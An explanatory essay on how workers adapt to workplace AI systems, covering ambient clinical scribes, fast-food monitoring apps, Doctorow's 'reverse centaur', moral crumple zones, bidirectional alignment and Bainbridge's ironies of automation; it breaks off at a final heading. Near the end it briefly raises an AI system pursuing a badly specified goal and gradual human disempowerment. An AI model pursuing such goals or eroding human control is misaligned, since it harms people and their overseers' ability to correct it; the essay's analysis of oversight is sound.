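# When workers adapt to AI systems instead of the systems adapting to them

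## What it means for workers to adapt to an AI system

When employers bring AI systems into warehouses, kitchens, clinics and software teams, workers often change their own habits to suit the systems. Some family doctors around Toronto, for example, use an ambient scribe, a program that records a consultation through a microphone and drafts the clinical note. When a patient points to a sore place and says it hurts "over here", the program records the words but not the gesture. A human scribe would see where the patient pointed, or ask. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) quote a doctor who now tells patients, "You have to tell me where 'here' is because the microphone doesn't understand." Another doctor repeats the place aloud ("right there on your medial left knee") and suspects that patients find this a little crazy.

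Adaptation is a lasting change in how a worker acts or judges, made to suit an AI system. A doctor who now describes every examination aloud for an AI scribe has adapted, but one who repeats a single sentence because a lorry went past has not. The change need not be bad. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* reports that some English clinicians who voiced their reasoning for a scribe thought it good practice, while others found it disruptive.

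Roboticists usually use "adaptation" to mean changes in the robot rather than in the worker. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that interact with people, uses it for a robot's ability to change what it does, for instance by lowering its voice in a noisy room. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) proposes a factory robot that would hand over parts more slowly or smoothly when the worker beside it keeps hesitating. Worker and system can also adapt to each other, as an intensive care doctor says in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*: "The AI has to learn you and you have to learn the AI."

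When people adapt to a system, they also change the conditions in which it operates. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives the example of hiring software, where applicants adjust their résumés to the software and recruiters may shift their criteria. The Toronto doctor's notes may likewise get better without any improvement in the software, because the patient has started saying "left knee".

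Alignment means making an AI system act on the aims and standards of the people it should serve. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, cites a definition in which an aligned AI produces the outcomes that its "creator and/or user" intends, without harmful side effects. The "and/or" leaves open whose intentions count, which matters in a workplace because the company that built the system, the employer that bought it and the person who uses it may all want different things. Shen and colleagues ask "with whom to align?" and observe that many papers refer to humans in general without specifying which ones.

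Whether workers adapt to an AI system or the system adapts to them often depends on the deployer, which is the organisation, usually the employer, that puts the system to work and sets its targets. Human oversight means that people monitor an automated system and have the power to stop, correct or overrule it. People who cannot intervene, or who have stopped monitoring, are not providing oversight. An override is a decision by a worker or manager to act against a system's recommendation.

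### Four kinds of adaptation

Workers can change their speed, their behaviour, the inputs they give a system, or their judgement.

Speed is the easiest adaptation to picture. A warehouse picker works faster because the robot brings the next shelf sooner. Other workers may speed up because software times them. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes an app that times how quickly workers walk to and from their cars. A worker who starts jogging across the car park has adapted to that app. The Inland Empire Labor and Community Center reports that Amazon and other large logistics employers in California use both robotics and productivity tracking.

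A change of behaviour means moving or speaking differently so that the system can work properly. The Toronto doctors do this, and so do clinicians in California interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). When a patient points at a rash, one of them says out loud which arm it is on. Another announces each stage of an examination while performing it. A factory worker might similarly set a tray down where the robot's camera captures it clearly.

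Workers change the inputs they give a system when they reword requests, tidy data or standardise parts. A physician in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* dictates a one-line introduction before entering the room so that the note has the right pronouns. A programmer may rewrite a request several times for a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little human direction. A manufacturer may redesign a bracket so that a gripper can hold it. Changes to inputs can overlap with changes to behaviour. Some of the Californian clinicians say stock phrases such as "lungs are clear" during the examination, which enters data but also changes how they talk in front of the patient.

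Workers adapt their judgement when they come to accept what they would once have rejected. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed a recruiting director whose team starts from an AI recommendation. The director said that once the recommendation is there, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Someone in that position might at first go along with a shortlist while privately thinking it poor. They would still hold their old standard without acting on it, and could apply it again if disagreeing became easier. Their judgement has fully adapted only when they no longer think the shortlist is poor.

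### Why a change of judgement is different

Workers check an output by comparing it with a standard. The first three kinds of adaptation change the work, or what goes into the system, but leave that standard unchanged. The Californian clinicians, for example, have adapted a good deal by narrating examinations and reciting stock phrases. But Guo and colleagues found that when a clinician says "possibly" and the draft states a firm diagnosis, clinicians restore the doubt before signing. The draft still falls short of their standard. If one of them, after a year of restoring the word "likely", came to feel that the flat version was good enough, the same draft would meet that clinician's lower standard without any change to the software.

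Workers' adaptation to an AI system is hard to detect. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 of the system's drafts a month and returns every one below a certain quality. The reviewer returns 20 in January and 5 in December. The drafts may have improved, through better software or more careful inputs, or the reviewer's threshold may have dropped. The count would be the same either way, so the deployer cannot tell from it whether oversight is working. To find out, someone would have to slip January's drafts back into the reviewer's pile, or show December's to a colleague who has never used the tool.

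Adaptation can do damage even when workers don't lower their standards. A reviewer who must keep up with a faster system may apply the same standard but check only half the drafts, or skim them all, and so miss errors. More time would largely fix this, but a reviewer whose standard has fallen would still pass the same bad drafts.

A change in workers' judgement can also be an improvement. Reviewers sometimes reject sound work because it looks unfamiliar, and they are right to stop once they know better. Ideally, workers would have calibrated trust, relying on the system more or less according to how reliable it is, though from the outside this can look just like a lowered standard.

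This also matters to developers, who may use people's choices as evidence of what people want. Shen and colleagues list six possible goals for alignment, including the preferences that people reveal by their behaviour. One drawback they give is that preferences adapt, which makes them an unreliable guide to what people really want or deserve. If a developer tunes an AI scribe towards whatever clinicians sign, the developer will count a clinician as satisfied even if she has just given up restoring the word "likely" when the scribe leaves it out.

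### Developer, deployer and worker

A workplace AI system involves three human parties, the developer, the deployer and the workers, and the term "the user" does not distinguish between them. For the headsets that Burger King began testing in 500 American restaurants in early 2026, OpenAI is the developer that supplies the underlying AI, Burger King is the deployer, and the restaurant crew are the workers. Crew members can ask a synthetic voice called Patty how to make a menu item. Durbin (2026) reports in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the system can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you". The company told her that the purpose was coaching and "not about scoring individuals". Managers can ask how their restaurant as a whole is scoring on friendliness, according to HRD's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*.

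A Burger King crew member might start pronouncing "thank you" distinctly at every order so that the headset picks it up. If Burger King wants those words said, the system is doing what it was deployed to do and is, by the definition above, well aligned with the company, but the worker is the one who has adapted. The system may also fail Burger King, since a crew can say every listed phrase and still be curt, and the company has been working on ways to capture tone. That is a separate failure. Better engineering might fix it, but workers would still be the ones adapting, and they might well have to adapt more thoroughly.

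How much workers must adapt depends heavily on choices the deployer makes after the developer has finished. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes two hypothetical firms using the same technology. In one, supervisors receive the AI's recommendations and decide what to do, and front-line staff receive instructions. In the other, front-line staff see each recommendation with an explanation and may override it, and the firm reviews the division of labour every quarter. Real deployers have this kind of power too. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's management told engineers it would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the retail business, which meant closer scrutiny of changes made with AI. Amazon raised the standard of checking by instruction, but a deployer can lower it just as easily by asking for more output in the same hours.

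### Three tests for a reversal

Alignment is supposed to run from people to machine: people hold the aims, and developers fit the system to them. A reversal would mean that the worker has become the part that gets fitted. Adaptation alone does not prove one, since people have always adjusted to their tools. Lee and colleagues compared workplaces by asking, among other things, who made the consequential decision, who could contest it and who absorbed the consequences. Three similar questions serve as a test:

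- Who sets the target?
- Who gives way when the system's output and the worker's judgement conflict?
- Who bears the cost of an error?

*Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a *Fast Company* report about Drivosity, an app that many drivers for the pizza chain Domino's must keep open on their own phones throughout a shift. It scores trips from 1 to 100. Managers reprimand drivers who fall below 85, and too many low scores can lock a driver out of the app, which amounts to dismissal because the job requires it. The account doesn't mention drivers having any say in setting that threshold. Employees say that nobody explains the scores clearly, so a driver who thinks a score is wrong has little basis for disputing it and can lose shifts even if the score is wrong.

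The Toronto doctor has probably changed more habits than the driver has, but fares better. Some doctors in that study chose their own scribe. Doctors can also edit a note that conflicts with their memory. The answer to the third question is less favorable, because correcting errors takes the doctor's time and a missed error may hurt the patient.

Workers may adapt to an AI system in some respects but not in others. Amazon set the targets for its warehouse staffing software, but managers in some warehouses ignored the software for a time because they thought it missed the context, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. The extra work a system creates can also fall on people an organisation chart would not suggest. One banker told Lee and colleagues about explaining loan refusals that underwriting software had issued: "They're not asking the system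 why they were denied; they're asking me." An Amazon engineer, in an account that People Matters takes from the Guardian, said that checking and correcting an AI tool's output often takes longer than doing the task unaided.

### Three views of adaptation

One view is that workers have come to serve the machine. The writer Cory Doctorow calls such a worker a reverse centaur, a person who assists a machine at the machine's pace. A more hopeful view is that people and AI should adapt to each other. Under this approach, known as bidirectional alignment, developers fit AI to people while people learn to understand, criticise and work with it. A third view is that adaptation weakens human oversight, whoever gains from it. This worry goes back to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation, which is that the machine takes over the routine work that gives people the practice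 they need to step in when it fails.

Supporters of these views disagree partly about values and partly about facts, and evidence can help with the facts. They disagree about who sets the pace of work once a system arrives, and about whether reviewers learn over the months where a system tends to fail and check those areas more closely, or simply check less. Mutual adaptation requires reviewers to learn in this way. Workers who no longer do a task may also lose the ability to recognise a bad result, and those who do recognise one may have no way to overrule the system or get anyone to change it.

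The views differ most on workers who adapt willingly and benefit from it. A doctor might like using an AI scribe, explain examinations more clearly because of it and go home earlier. Doctorow's complaint hardly applies here, and advocates of mutual adaptation would count the case as a success. Someone worried about oversight would still want to know whether the doctor would notice an error in the note after a year of using the scribe.

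## The view that workers now serve the machine

The Canadian novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow set out the idea of the reverse centaur in columns and a speech in 2025, and then in a June 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. In automation theory, he explains, a centaur is a person who gets help from a machine, like a human head on a tireless body. Anyone who drives a car or uses a spell checker is a centaur. In a reverse centaur, the machine is the head, and the person does whatever the machine can't.

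Doctorow's *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025) compares two freelance writers, one of them Doctorow himself. He wanted to quote a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he used Whisper, a free OpenAI model, to transcribe 30 hours of audio on his laptop. He then searched the transcripts, found the passage and checked it against the recording. The other writer produced nearly all of a 64-page summer supplement for the publisher Hearst, including a reading guide full of books that a chatbot had made up. The journalist Jason Koebler had worked on similar lists as an intern, but with two other interns, supervised by an experienced journalist and backed by a fact-checking department.

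Doctorow doesn't know whether anyone told the Hearst writer to use AI, but he argues that nobody needed to, because one person couldn't have filled the supplement without it. He makes the same point about programmers in *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers* (2025). Drawing on *New York Times* reporting, he says Amazon raised their quotas beyond what they could meet without AI but didn't order them to use it.

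Doctorow asks who a technology does things for, and who it does them to. *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Solove, 2026) quotes the book's answer that technical characteristics matter less than "the power relationships of the people who use the device". Whisper made Doctorow a centaur because he decided when to use it. If an editor had handed him 30 hours of audio every morning and wanted ten articles by noon, the same model on the same laptop would have made him a reverse centaur.

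### Why employers would want reverse centaurs

In *Cory Doctorow* (McGuirk, 2026), an interview in the magazine *Red Pepper*, Doctorow says that when workers lead automation, they tend to use the time it saves to do the job better, while employers who lead it tend to seek more output at lower cost.

Doctorow's speech *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025) describes two ways a hospital could use AI in radiology. In the first, radiologists who read about 100 X-rays a day get an instant second opinion, and look again if the AI suggests they have missed a tumour. They may get through only 98 a day, but they find more tumours. In the second, the hospital fires nine in ten of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year and pays half of that to the AI company. The remaining radiologists check the AI's diagnoses and sign them. If the hospital takes as many X-rays as before, each radiologist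 now has 1,000 to check a day. Over an eight-hour day, the time for each X-ray falls from nearly five minutes to about 29 seconds.

Doctorow thinks investors are betting on the second arrangement, since nobody would put hundreds of billions of dollars into making radiology more expensive. He also argues in Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026) that experts have bargaining power because people with money need them, so investors like a technology that is supposed to replace expertise with money.

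Doctorow finds a precedent in the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. By his account, they did not fear technology. Weavers served seven-year apprenticeships on the most advanced machinery of the day and used their power to keep up the quality of cloth. They turned to sabotage only after Parliament ignored laws that gave their guilds a say in automation. He argues that factory owners wanted machines a child could work, even if the cloth was worse.

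The radiology example is invented, so it shows how a hospital could create reverse centaurs, not how often hospitals do. The Hearst and Amazon cases are real and show employers setting workloads that leave workers little choice about using AI. Doctorow also claims that companies create and fund AI tools expressly to create reverse centaurs. He infers this from what would make the investment profitable, which is weaker evidence.

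### Marx, Braverman and the leftover work

Karl Marx made a similar complaint about factories in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He wrote that a craftsman uses a tool and starts its movements, whereas in a factory the machine uses the worker, who has to follow its movements and becomes its "living appendage".

The American writer Harry Braverman was more concerned with who holds the knowledge. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) argues that modern managers separate planning work from doing it. They collect what skilled workers know, decide in an office how to do each task, and issue instructions. One of his examples is the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal according to a program. The machinist who once decided how to make the cut now minds a machine that follows someone else's decisions. Doctorow expects something similar for programmers, except that the AI takes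 over the creative problem-solving and the programmer reviews the code it writes.

In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014), Ekbia and Nardi argue that designers of earlier systems tried to keep people out at nearly every point, but that newer systems push critical tasks back onto people. They call this heteromation. It brings back some of the people automation had pushed out, and according to *From Form to Content*, it relies on masses of free or cheap labour. Doctorow cites the writer Laura Preston, whose job was to answer questions that a property company's chatbot couldn't handle, so that customers wouldn't realise they had been talking to a chatbot. The delivery driver he describes is needed for a similar reason, because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the porch.

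### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, but that this protects the technology instead of the person. This happens when control has largely passed to the machine and its makers but the person nearest to the machine is still held responsible.

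One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. In normal flight, an Airbus computer overrides any command that would make the plane stall. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in such aircraft, watching the systems more than controlling the plane. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the computer handed control to the crew without the usual protection. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pointing it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

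Rules on responsibility largely ignore this division of control. In the United States the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then takes over and fails, only the pilot can be at fault. American news reports on Flight 447 also concentrated on the crew. CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that plane.

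Elish thinks the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover, so she does not claim they were blameless. Nor does she claim this of the safety driver in her most recent case, in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver looked down before the crash and may have been watching a video. But Uber's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In both cases, the person nearest the machine made a real mistake, but their share of the blame was larger than their share of control over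 what happened.

The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the harm was discovered slowly, after months of investigation, and that technicians could not see the fault. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, public accidents in which the system worked as designed and the operator seemed able to intervene.

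A human checker who approves an AI system's output fits that description well. The Therac-25 technician could not see the error, but a radiologist who signs an AI diagnosis has had the image on the screen. Anyone looking back can point to the moment when the radiologist could have rejected the diagnosis, but it is much harder to see afterwards that the radiologist had only 29 seconds. The radiologist has the formal power to overrule the AI but not the time to use it, so the hospital can say that a human checked every diagnosis while getting very little human oversight.

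Doctorow borrows Elish's term but makes a stronger claim, that the human is there less to catch the AI's errors than to take the blame for them. Elish says only that people may end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally", and her cases don't show that anyone planned it. Airlines, for example, employ pilots to fly planes, not to take the blame for crashes. But even a hospital that wanted its radiologists to catch errors would make them scapegoats if it gave them 1,000 X-rays a day.

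### Whether the machine is the master

It seems odd to say that workers serve a machine, since a machine has no aims of its own. Doctorow describes Amazon delivery drivers surrounded by cameras that deduct points when drivers look in the wrong direction and monitor their mouths because Amazon forbids singing. He says that "the van drives the driver", but Amazon made the rule about singing and set the drivers' quota. Doctorow largely accepts this, since his explanations always come back to employers and investors. Marx also remarked that workers needed time to learn to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it. Solove, who admires Doctorow's book, adds that talk of AI as an uncontrollable monster hides the people who create and deploy it.

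This rules out the most dramatic kind of reversal, in which people take their aims from a machine. The cameras, like Burger King's headsets, may be well aligned with the company that uses them. Roles within the job can still be reversed, so that the worker assists the tool. The Hearst writer easily meets two of the three tests for this, because someone else decided how much he had to produce and he took the public blame for the errors. He still had the power to overrule the chatbot, since he could have struck out the invented books. With that workload, though, using this power properly would probably have meant missing the deadline.

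Workers also sometimes adapt more than their employer wants. Suppose an Amazon driver with a blocked nose tries to keep his mouth closed in case the camera registers him as singing. Amazon gains nothing from his discomfort. He is adapting to a limitation of the camera. With a better camera he could breathe through his mouth, but he would still have the same quota.

As a remedy for the quota, Doctorow wants American law to let all the workers in an industry bargain with all its employers at once, as Hollywood's writers could when they won limits on AI in 2023. Anna Gielas, who reviewed the book in ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, finds his diagnosis compelling but his remedies thin. She notes that he overlooks models that work in other countries, such as German works councils and industry-wide bargaining in the Nordic countries.

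### Risks from more capable AI

Doctorow also dismisses the fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In his speech he calls it "nonsense" and says that expecting a word-guessing program to become sentient is like breeding faster horses and expecting one to give birth to a locomotive. He adds that warnings of doom help AI companies by making their products sound powerful.

Doctorow's account of work doesn't support this conclusion. It explains who controls AI systems now and who gains from them, but gives little evidence about how capable later systems will be. The danger can be real even though companies may well profit from talk of it. It also doesn't depend on sentience. A virus can kill millions of people without being conscious, and an AI system could pursue a badly specified goal in the same way. Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, calls the reverse-centaur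 analogy "phenomenal" but thinks it harmful to tell people that AI will blow over.

Doctorow's claim that AI can't do your job also depends on what AI can do, and AI systems have become much more capable since he made it in December 2025. His argument about reverse centaurs doesn't depend on that claim. Even if the hospital's AI made fewer mistakes than any radiologist, someone with 29 seconds per X-ray would still be accountable for the remaining mistakes.

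His concerns overlap with those of the people he dismisses. Some AI safety researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of institutions because handing each decision to AI makes sense for whoever is in charge. A workplace full of people who are checkers in name only could be an early stage of that.

### Workers who like the tools

Doctorow responds to the objection that many people enjoy using AI at work by arguing that those who love the tools and those who hate them are mostly in different situations. The programmers he hears from who love AI are nearly all senior people who decide for themselves when to use it. They might ask it for style sheets that make a web page look right in several browsers, which are tedious to write and easy to check. Those who hate AI more often work for employers who fired their colleagues and left them with the extra work.

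This is plausible, but Doctorow relies on anecdotes. A survey could test it by asking workers whether they or their employers chose the tool and set the workload. Senior programmers have more freedom to choose than junior ones, but they are also better at spotting bad code, so they might enjoy the tools more even if an employer had imposed them. And someone who had no say in getting an AI tool may still come to like it, which Doctorow's rule would not predict.

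Workers can also gradually lose the choice of whether to use a tool after it arrives. A doctor may choose an AI scribe, like it and go home earlier for a few months, until the clinic notices the spare time and adds six appointments a day. The doctor would then need the scribe to see all the patients and would have less time to correct its notes. Doctorow accepts that centaurs can make poor choices about AI but emphasizes that the choices are their own. The doctor's freedom to choose does little to help a patient whose notes are wrong.

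## The view that people and AI should adapt to each other

People have always had to learn to use their tools. A new driver learns how hard to press the brake and a typist learns where the keys are, and nobody thinks this makes them subservient to the car or the keyboard. A doctor who says "left knee" aloud so that an AI scribe can record it could be seen the same way. She says a few extra words and has less to type. If she refused on principle, she would lose that benefit without helping her patients.

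Weyl, Evans and White made a similar argument about whole organisations in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (July 2026), using the example of electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Replacing the steam engine with an electric one made power cheaper but left everything else as it was. The larger gains came when owners put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the factory around the work. Weyl and colleagues think companies that use AI only to speed up existing tasks are still like the factories that had replaced only the engine.

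They want societies to redesign their institutions, norms and skills to use AI safely and share its benefits. They call this "reverse alignment", though they don't mean that people should take their aims from machines. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system "will underdeliver on its potential or cause serious harm" in a society that isn't ready for it. At an August 2026 event described in RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, Weyl contrasted the enormous spending on AI with the "minimal" spending on adapting to it.

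Some evidence suggests that people haven't yet learned to use AI well. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. They also cite research in which AI systems delegated tasks to people well, but people delegated poorly to AI because they misjudged their own abilities. Practice might help. Experienced users of coding agents, for example, interrupt them more often than new users do.

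The comparison with ordinary tools such as keyboards, which don't suggest whom to hire, is weaker when a system affects the worker's judgement. The recruiting director's team, for example, feels it has to defend any departure from the AI's recommendation.

### Two directions of alignment

Shen and colleagues turn the idea of mutual adaptation into a framework with two directions. One is aligning AI to humans, which is what most researchers mean by alignment. Developers find out what people value, for instance by asking them to rate a system's answers, and then train or customise the system accordingly. The other is "aligning humans to AI", which sounds more alarming than it is. It covers four things:

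- **Understanding:** People learn what AI can do and how to make sense of its outputs, through training courses or explanations from the system.
- **Critique:** They look for errors and bias, audit systems already in use, and adjust their trust to a system's track record.
- **Collaboration:** They learn to write better requests, delegate tasks and pick up skills from AI tutors.
- **Adaptation:** Individuals and societies change their behaviour in response to AI. This includes passing laws to regulate it.

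Shen and colleagues want people to think critically about AI, so a radiologist who accepts every diagnosis an AI system makes would be a failure of human alignment, even though she has adapted to the system completely. They also don't want people to adopt an AI system's goals, because human values remain the target in both directions of adaptation. But their framework doesn't clearly exclude adaptation that benefits only an employer. Its definition covers any "behavioural adaptation" to AI, which includes a warehouse picker speeding up to match a robot.

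Helping people understand AI may also be harder than it seems. Shen and colleagues mention an earlier study in which explanations that developers considered effective did not help people find an AI system's errors. They found that researchers had concentrated on explaining particular decisions and had done much less to teach people general skills for using and criticising AI. Most of the studies of collaboration they reviewed also assumed that the AI was less capable than the person. They suggest that people could catch such systems' mistakes by asking the AI to justify each step or by checking its work in groups. They leave it to future research to find out how people could check work beyond their own abilities.

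The wording has since become softer. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) refers to aligning humans "with" AI instead of "to" it. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a research workshop, puts more emphasis on people's ability to steer and correct AI systems while using them.

### An experiment with simulated people

*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) tested whether two partners do better when both adapt than when only the AI does. The main task is a navigation game on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The AI has to reach a goal but sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it. Its partner sees the whole map and guides it with short messages, such as a compass direction or a number from one to four. The AI can reply with requests and proposals. The pair gain 50 points for reaching the goal within 80 steps, and lose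 one point for each step, five for each collision and a small amount for each symbol they send.

The partner is a neural network that stands in for a person. It has a table of which messages to send in which situations, and when it receives a message from the AI, it has a one in ten chance of revising the table. It also sometimes makes mistakes, such as sending the wrong symbol. The AI learns by trial and error how to respond to the messages and what to send back. A third program, the instructor, sometimes guides the simulated person.

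Li and Song also limit how far each side may drift from its original behaviour. They measure drift with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the simulated person used to send "north" nine times out of ten in some situation and now sends it five times out of ten, its drift has increased. Each side has its own drift budget. Drift within the budget costs nothing, but beyond it the training procedure adds a penalty:

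penalty = λ × max(0, drift − budget)

The weight λ grows for as long as a side is over budget, so the pressure to return to its earlier behaviour keeps increasing.

Pairs in which both sides adapted reached the goal in 85.5% of games, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted, a gain of about 15 percentage points, or 21.6% in relative terms. Li and Song also report a 46% improvement in "synergy", a composite score that rewards partners for being different from each other as well as for working well together. They say that robustness to unfamiliar conditions improved by 23%, but give no table of results to support this.

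Even the 15-point gain is hard to interpret. In the comparison condition, Li and Song fixed the simulated person's behaviour, but they also removed the instructor and a component that translates between the two networks' internal representations. Any of these changes could have lowered the success rate. They also tested 15 variants of their method, which succeeded only 3% to 16% of the time, and don't explain why these did so much worse than the main version.

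Li and Song acknowledge that no real people took part in the navigation game. The game therefore shows that researchers can build a system in which both sides adapt within limits, but it doesn't show that workers would benefit from one. The simulated person never gets tired, and it shares a single score with the AI, so the two can't have different goals. A picker and an employer may well disagree about how fast the picker should work. Someone would also have to decide how much a real worker may change, and a programmer can't enforce that limit by adding a penalty to an equation. Li and Song say that the proper limits on AI's influence over human thinking need wider discussion.

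Some earlier studies involved small numbers of real people. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of research on mutual adaptation, lists human-robot studies with 12 and 18 participants.

### When only one side can lose its job

The main objection to mutual adaptation is that it may not be mutual in practice. Domino's can discipline a driver who scores badly on its app, but the driver has no comparable power over the app. Employers also have a financial reason to prefer that workers adapt, because telling staff to speak more clearly costs almost nothing, while paying a developer to improve speech recognition could be expensive.

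Workers who adapt successfully can make this worse by hiding the system's faults. If every doctor says "left knee" instead of pointing, the notes come out right, and the developer may never learn that the scribe can't handle pointing. If some doctors refuse to adapt, their notes will contain errors that might prompt the developer to fix the scribe.

The framework can make a one-sided arrangement look mutual, because Shen and colleagues include organisations among the "humans" with whom AI should be aligned. Suppose a developer adjusts Burger King's headsets to track the phrases the company cares about, and restaurant crews learn to pronounce those phrases clearly. This would count as adaptation in both directions, because the AI has adapted to Burger King's managers and the crews have adapted to the AI, even though nobody has adapted anything to the crews.

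Adaptation is often one-sided in research too. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, people adapted to AI in 12, AI adapted to people in eight, and both adapted in only seven. In the other 23, neither side adapted. Only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond a single episode, though adaptation may take months. These figures reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often employers leave the adapting to their staff.

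Weyl and colleagues accept part of the objection. They warn that when investment in skills and organisations falls behind, "work is reorganized faster than people can retrain, bargain or move". This seriously weakens the comparison with ordinary tools, since a learner driver can usually take more lessons before the test. Some participants at the RadicalxChange event went further and saw reliance on AI as a risk in itself. They wanted to organise people in ways that don't depend on advanced computing.

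Shen and colleagues can reply that their framework is meant to give people more control. They want people to be able to recognise and stop harmful behaviour in systems already in use, so they propose reliable ways to override AI, dashboards that warn of possible problems, and exercises in which people practise intervening. They also want developers to combine the values of different groups fairly, including groups that don't use AI but are affected by it. A workplace where only the staff adapt would fall well short of these aims.

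This is a good answer to the charge that the framework endorses one-sided adaptation, but it doesn't explain how to prevent such adaptation. An override button is of little use to a driver who will lose shifts for pressing it. Shen and colleagues list job losses, retraining and inequality among the effects of AI that deserve study, but they don't discuss employers' power over workers. Weyl and colleagues say more about how workplaces should change. They recommend fewer layers of hierarchy and temporary teams that cut across departments, but employers would still have to want these changes or be forced to make them.

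### Signs that the AI side has moved

Moghaddam and Alipour describe how an AI system could adapt to workers in an imaginary factory aisle where robots deliver parts. When an operator repeatedly waves a robot aside, the system treats this as a preference about pace and learns from it over later shifts. Engineers test each change alongside the current version before it takes effect, and can reverse it afterwards. The system records how waiting time is shared between people and robots, and monitors for signs that operators are becoming too trusting, such as no longer looking up when a robot approaches.

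Supporters of this view argue that all the necessary technology already exists. But the deployer would have to agree to treat workers as a source of information when they wave a robot away. A different employer could use the same sensors to count how often each worker delayed a delivery.

In a real workplace, the best evidence of mutual adaptation would be a record showing that workers complained and that the developer or deployer then changed the system. Workers should also be able to drop their workarounds. For example, if an AI scribe began asking which knee a patient meant, the doctor could stop announcing it. Studies of what workers want from AI can't supply this evidence because they don't track whether the systems changed.

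Some changes would be better evidence than others that a system adapts to workers. Developers update software regularly, so a fix that follows a complaint might have happened anyway, and employers have their own reasons to correct faults that slow down work. A change that workers requested and the employer had reason to resist, such as a slower pace, would be stronger evidence. If a company quickly fixed errors that workers reported but never changed a target they objected to, the system would be adapting mainly to the company.

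An AI system can adapt to a worker in a way that harms them. For example, a warehouse robot could learn each picker's top speed and then deliver shelves at exactly that rate. A researcher who measured only how much the robot had adjusted to each person would count it as a success. Shen and colleagues list how to measure bidirectional alignment as an open question, and any good measure would have to distinguish this robot from one that slows down when the picker is tired.

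## The view that adaptation weakens human oversight

A worker can adapt willingly to a system that also adapts to her and still get worse at noticing when it goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this happens in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge wrote that engineers who automate a process may see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But engineers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so operators have to do the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

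Monitoring an automated system doesn't maintain the skills needed to take over from it. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. The expert will also probably have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

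Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators who suddenly have to take over from a computer don't have that time, and neither did the crew of Flight 447 when the autopilot disconnected. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

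Even monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, operators can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Thirty years later, the review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

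### From too many prompts to weaker judgement

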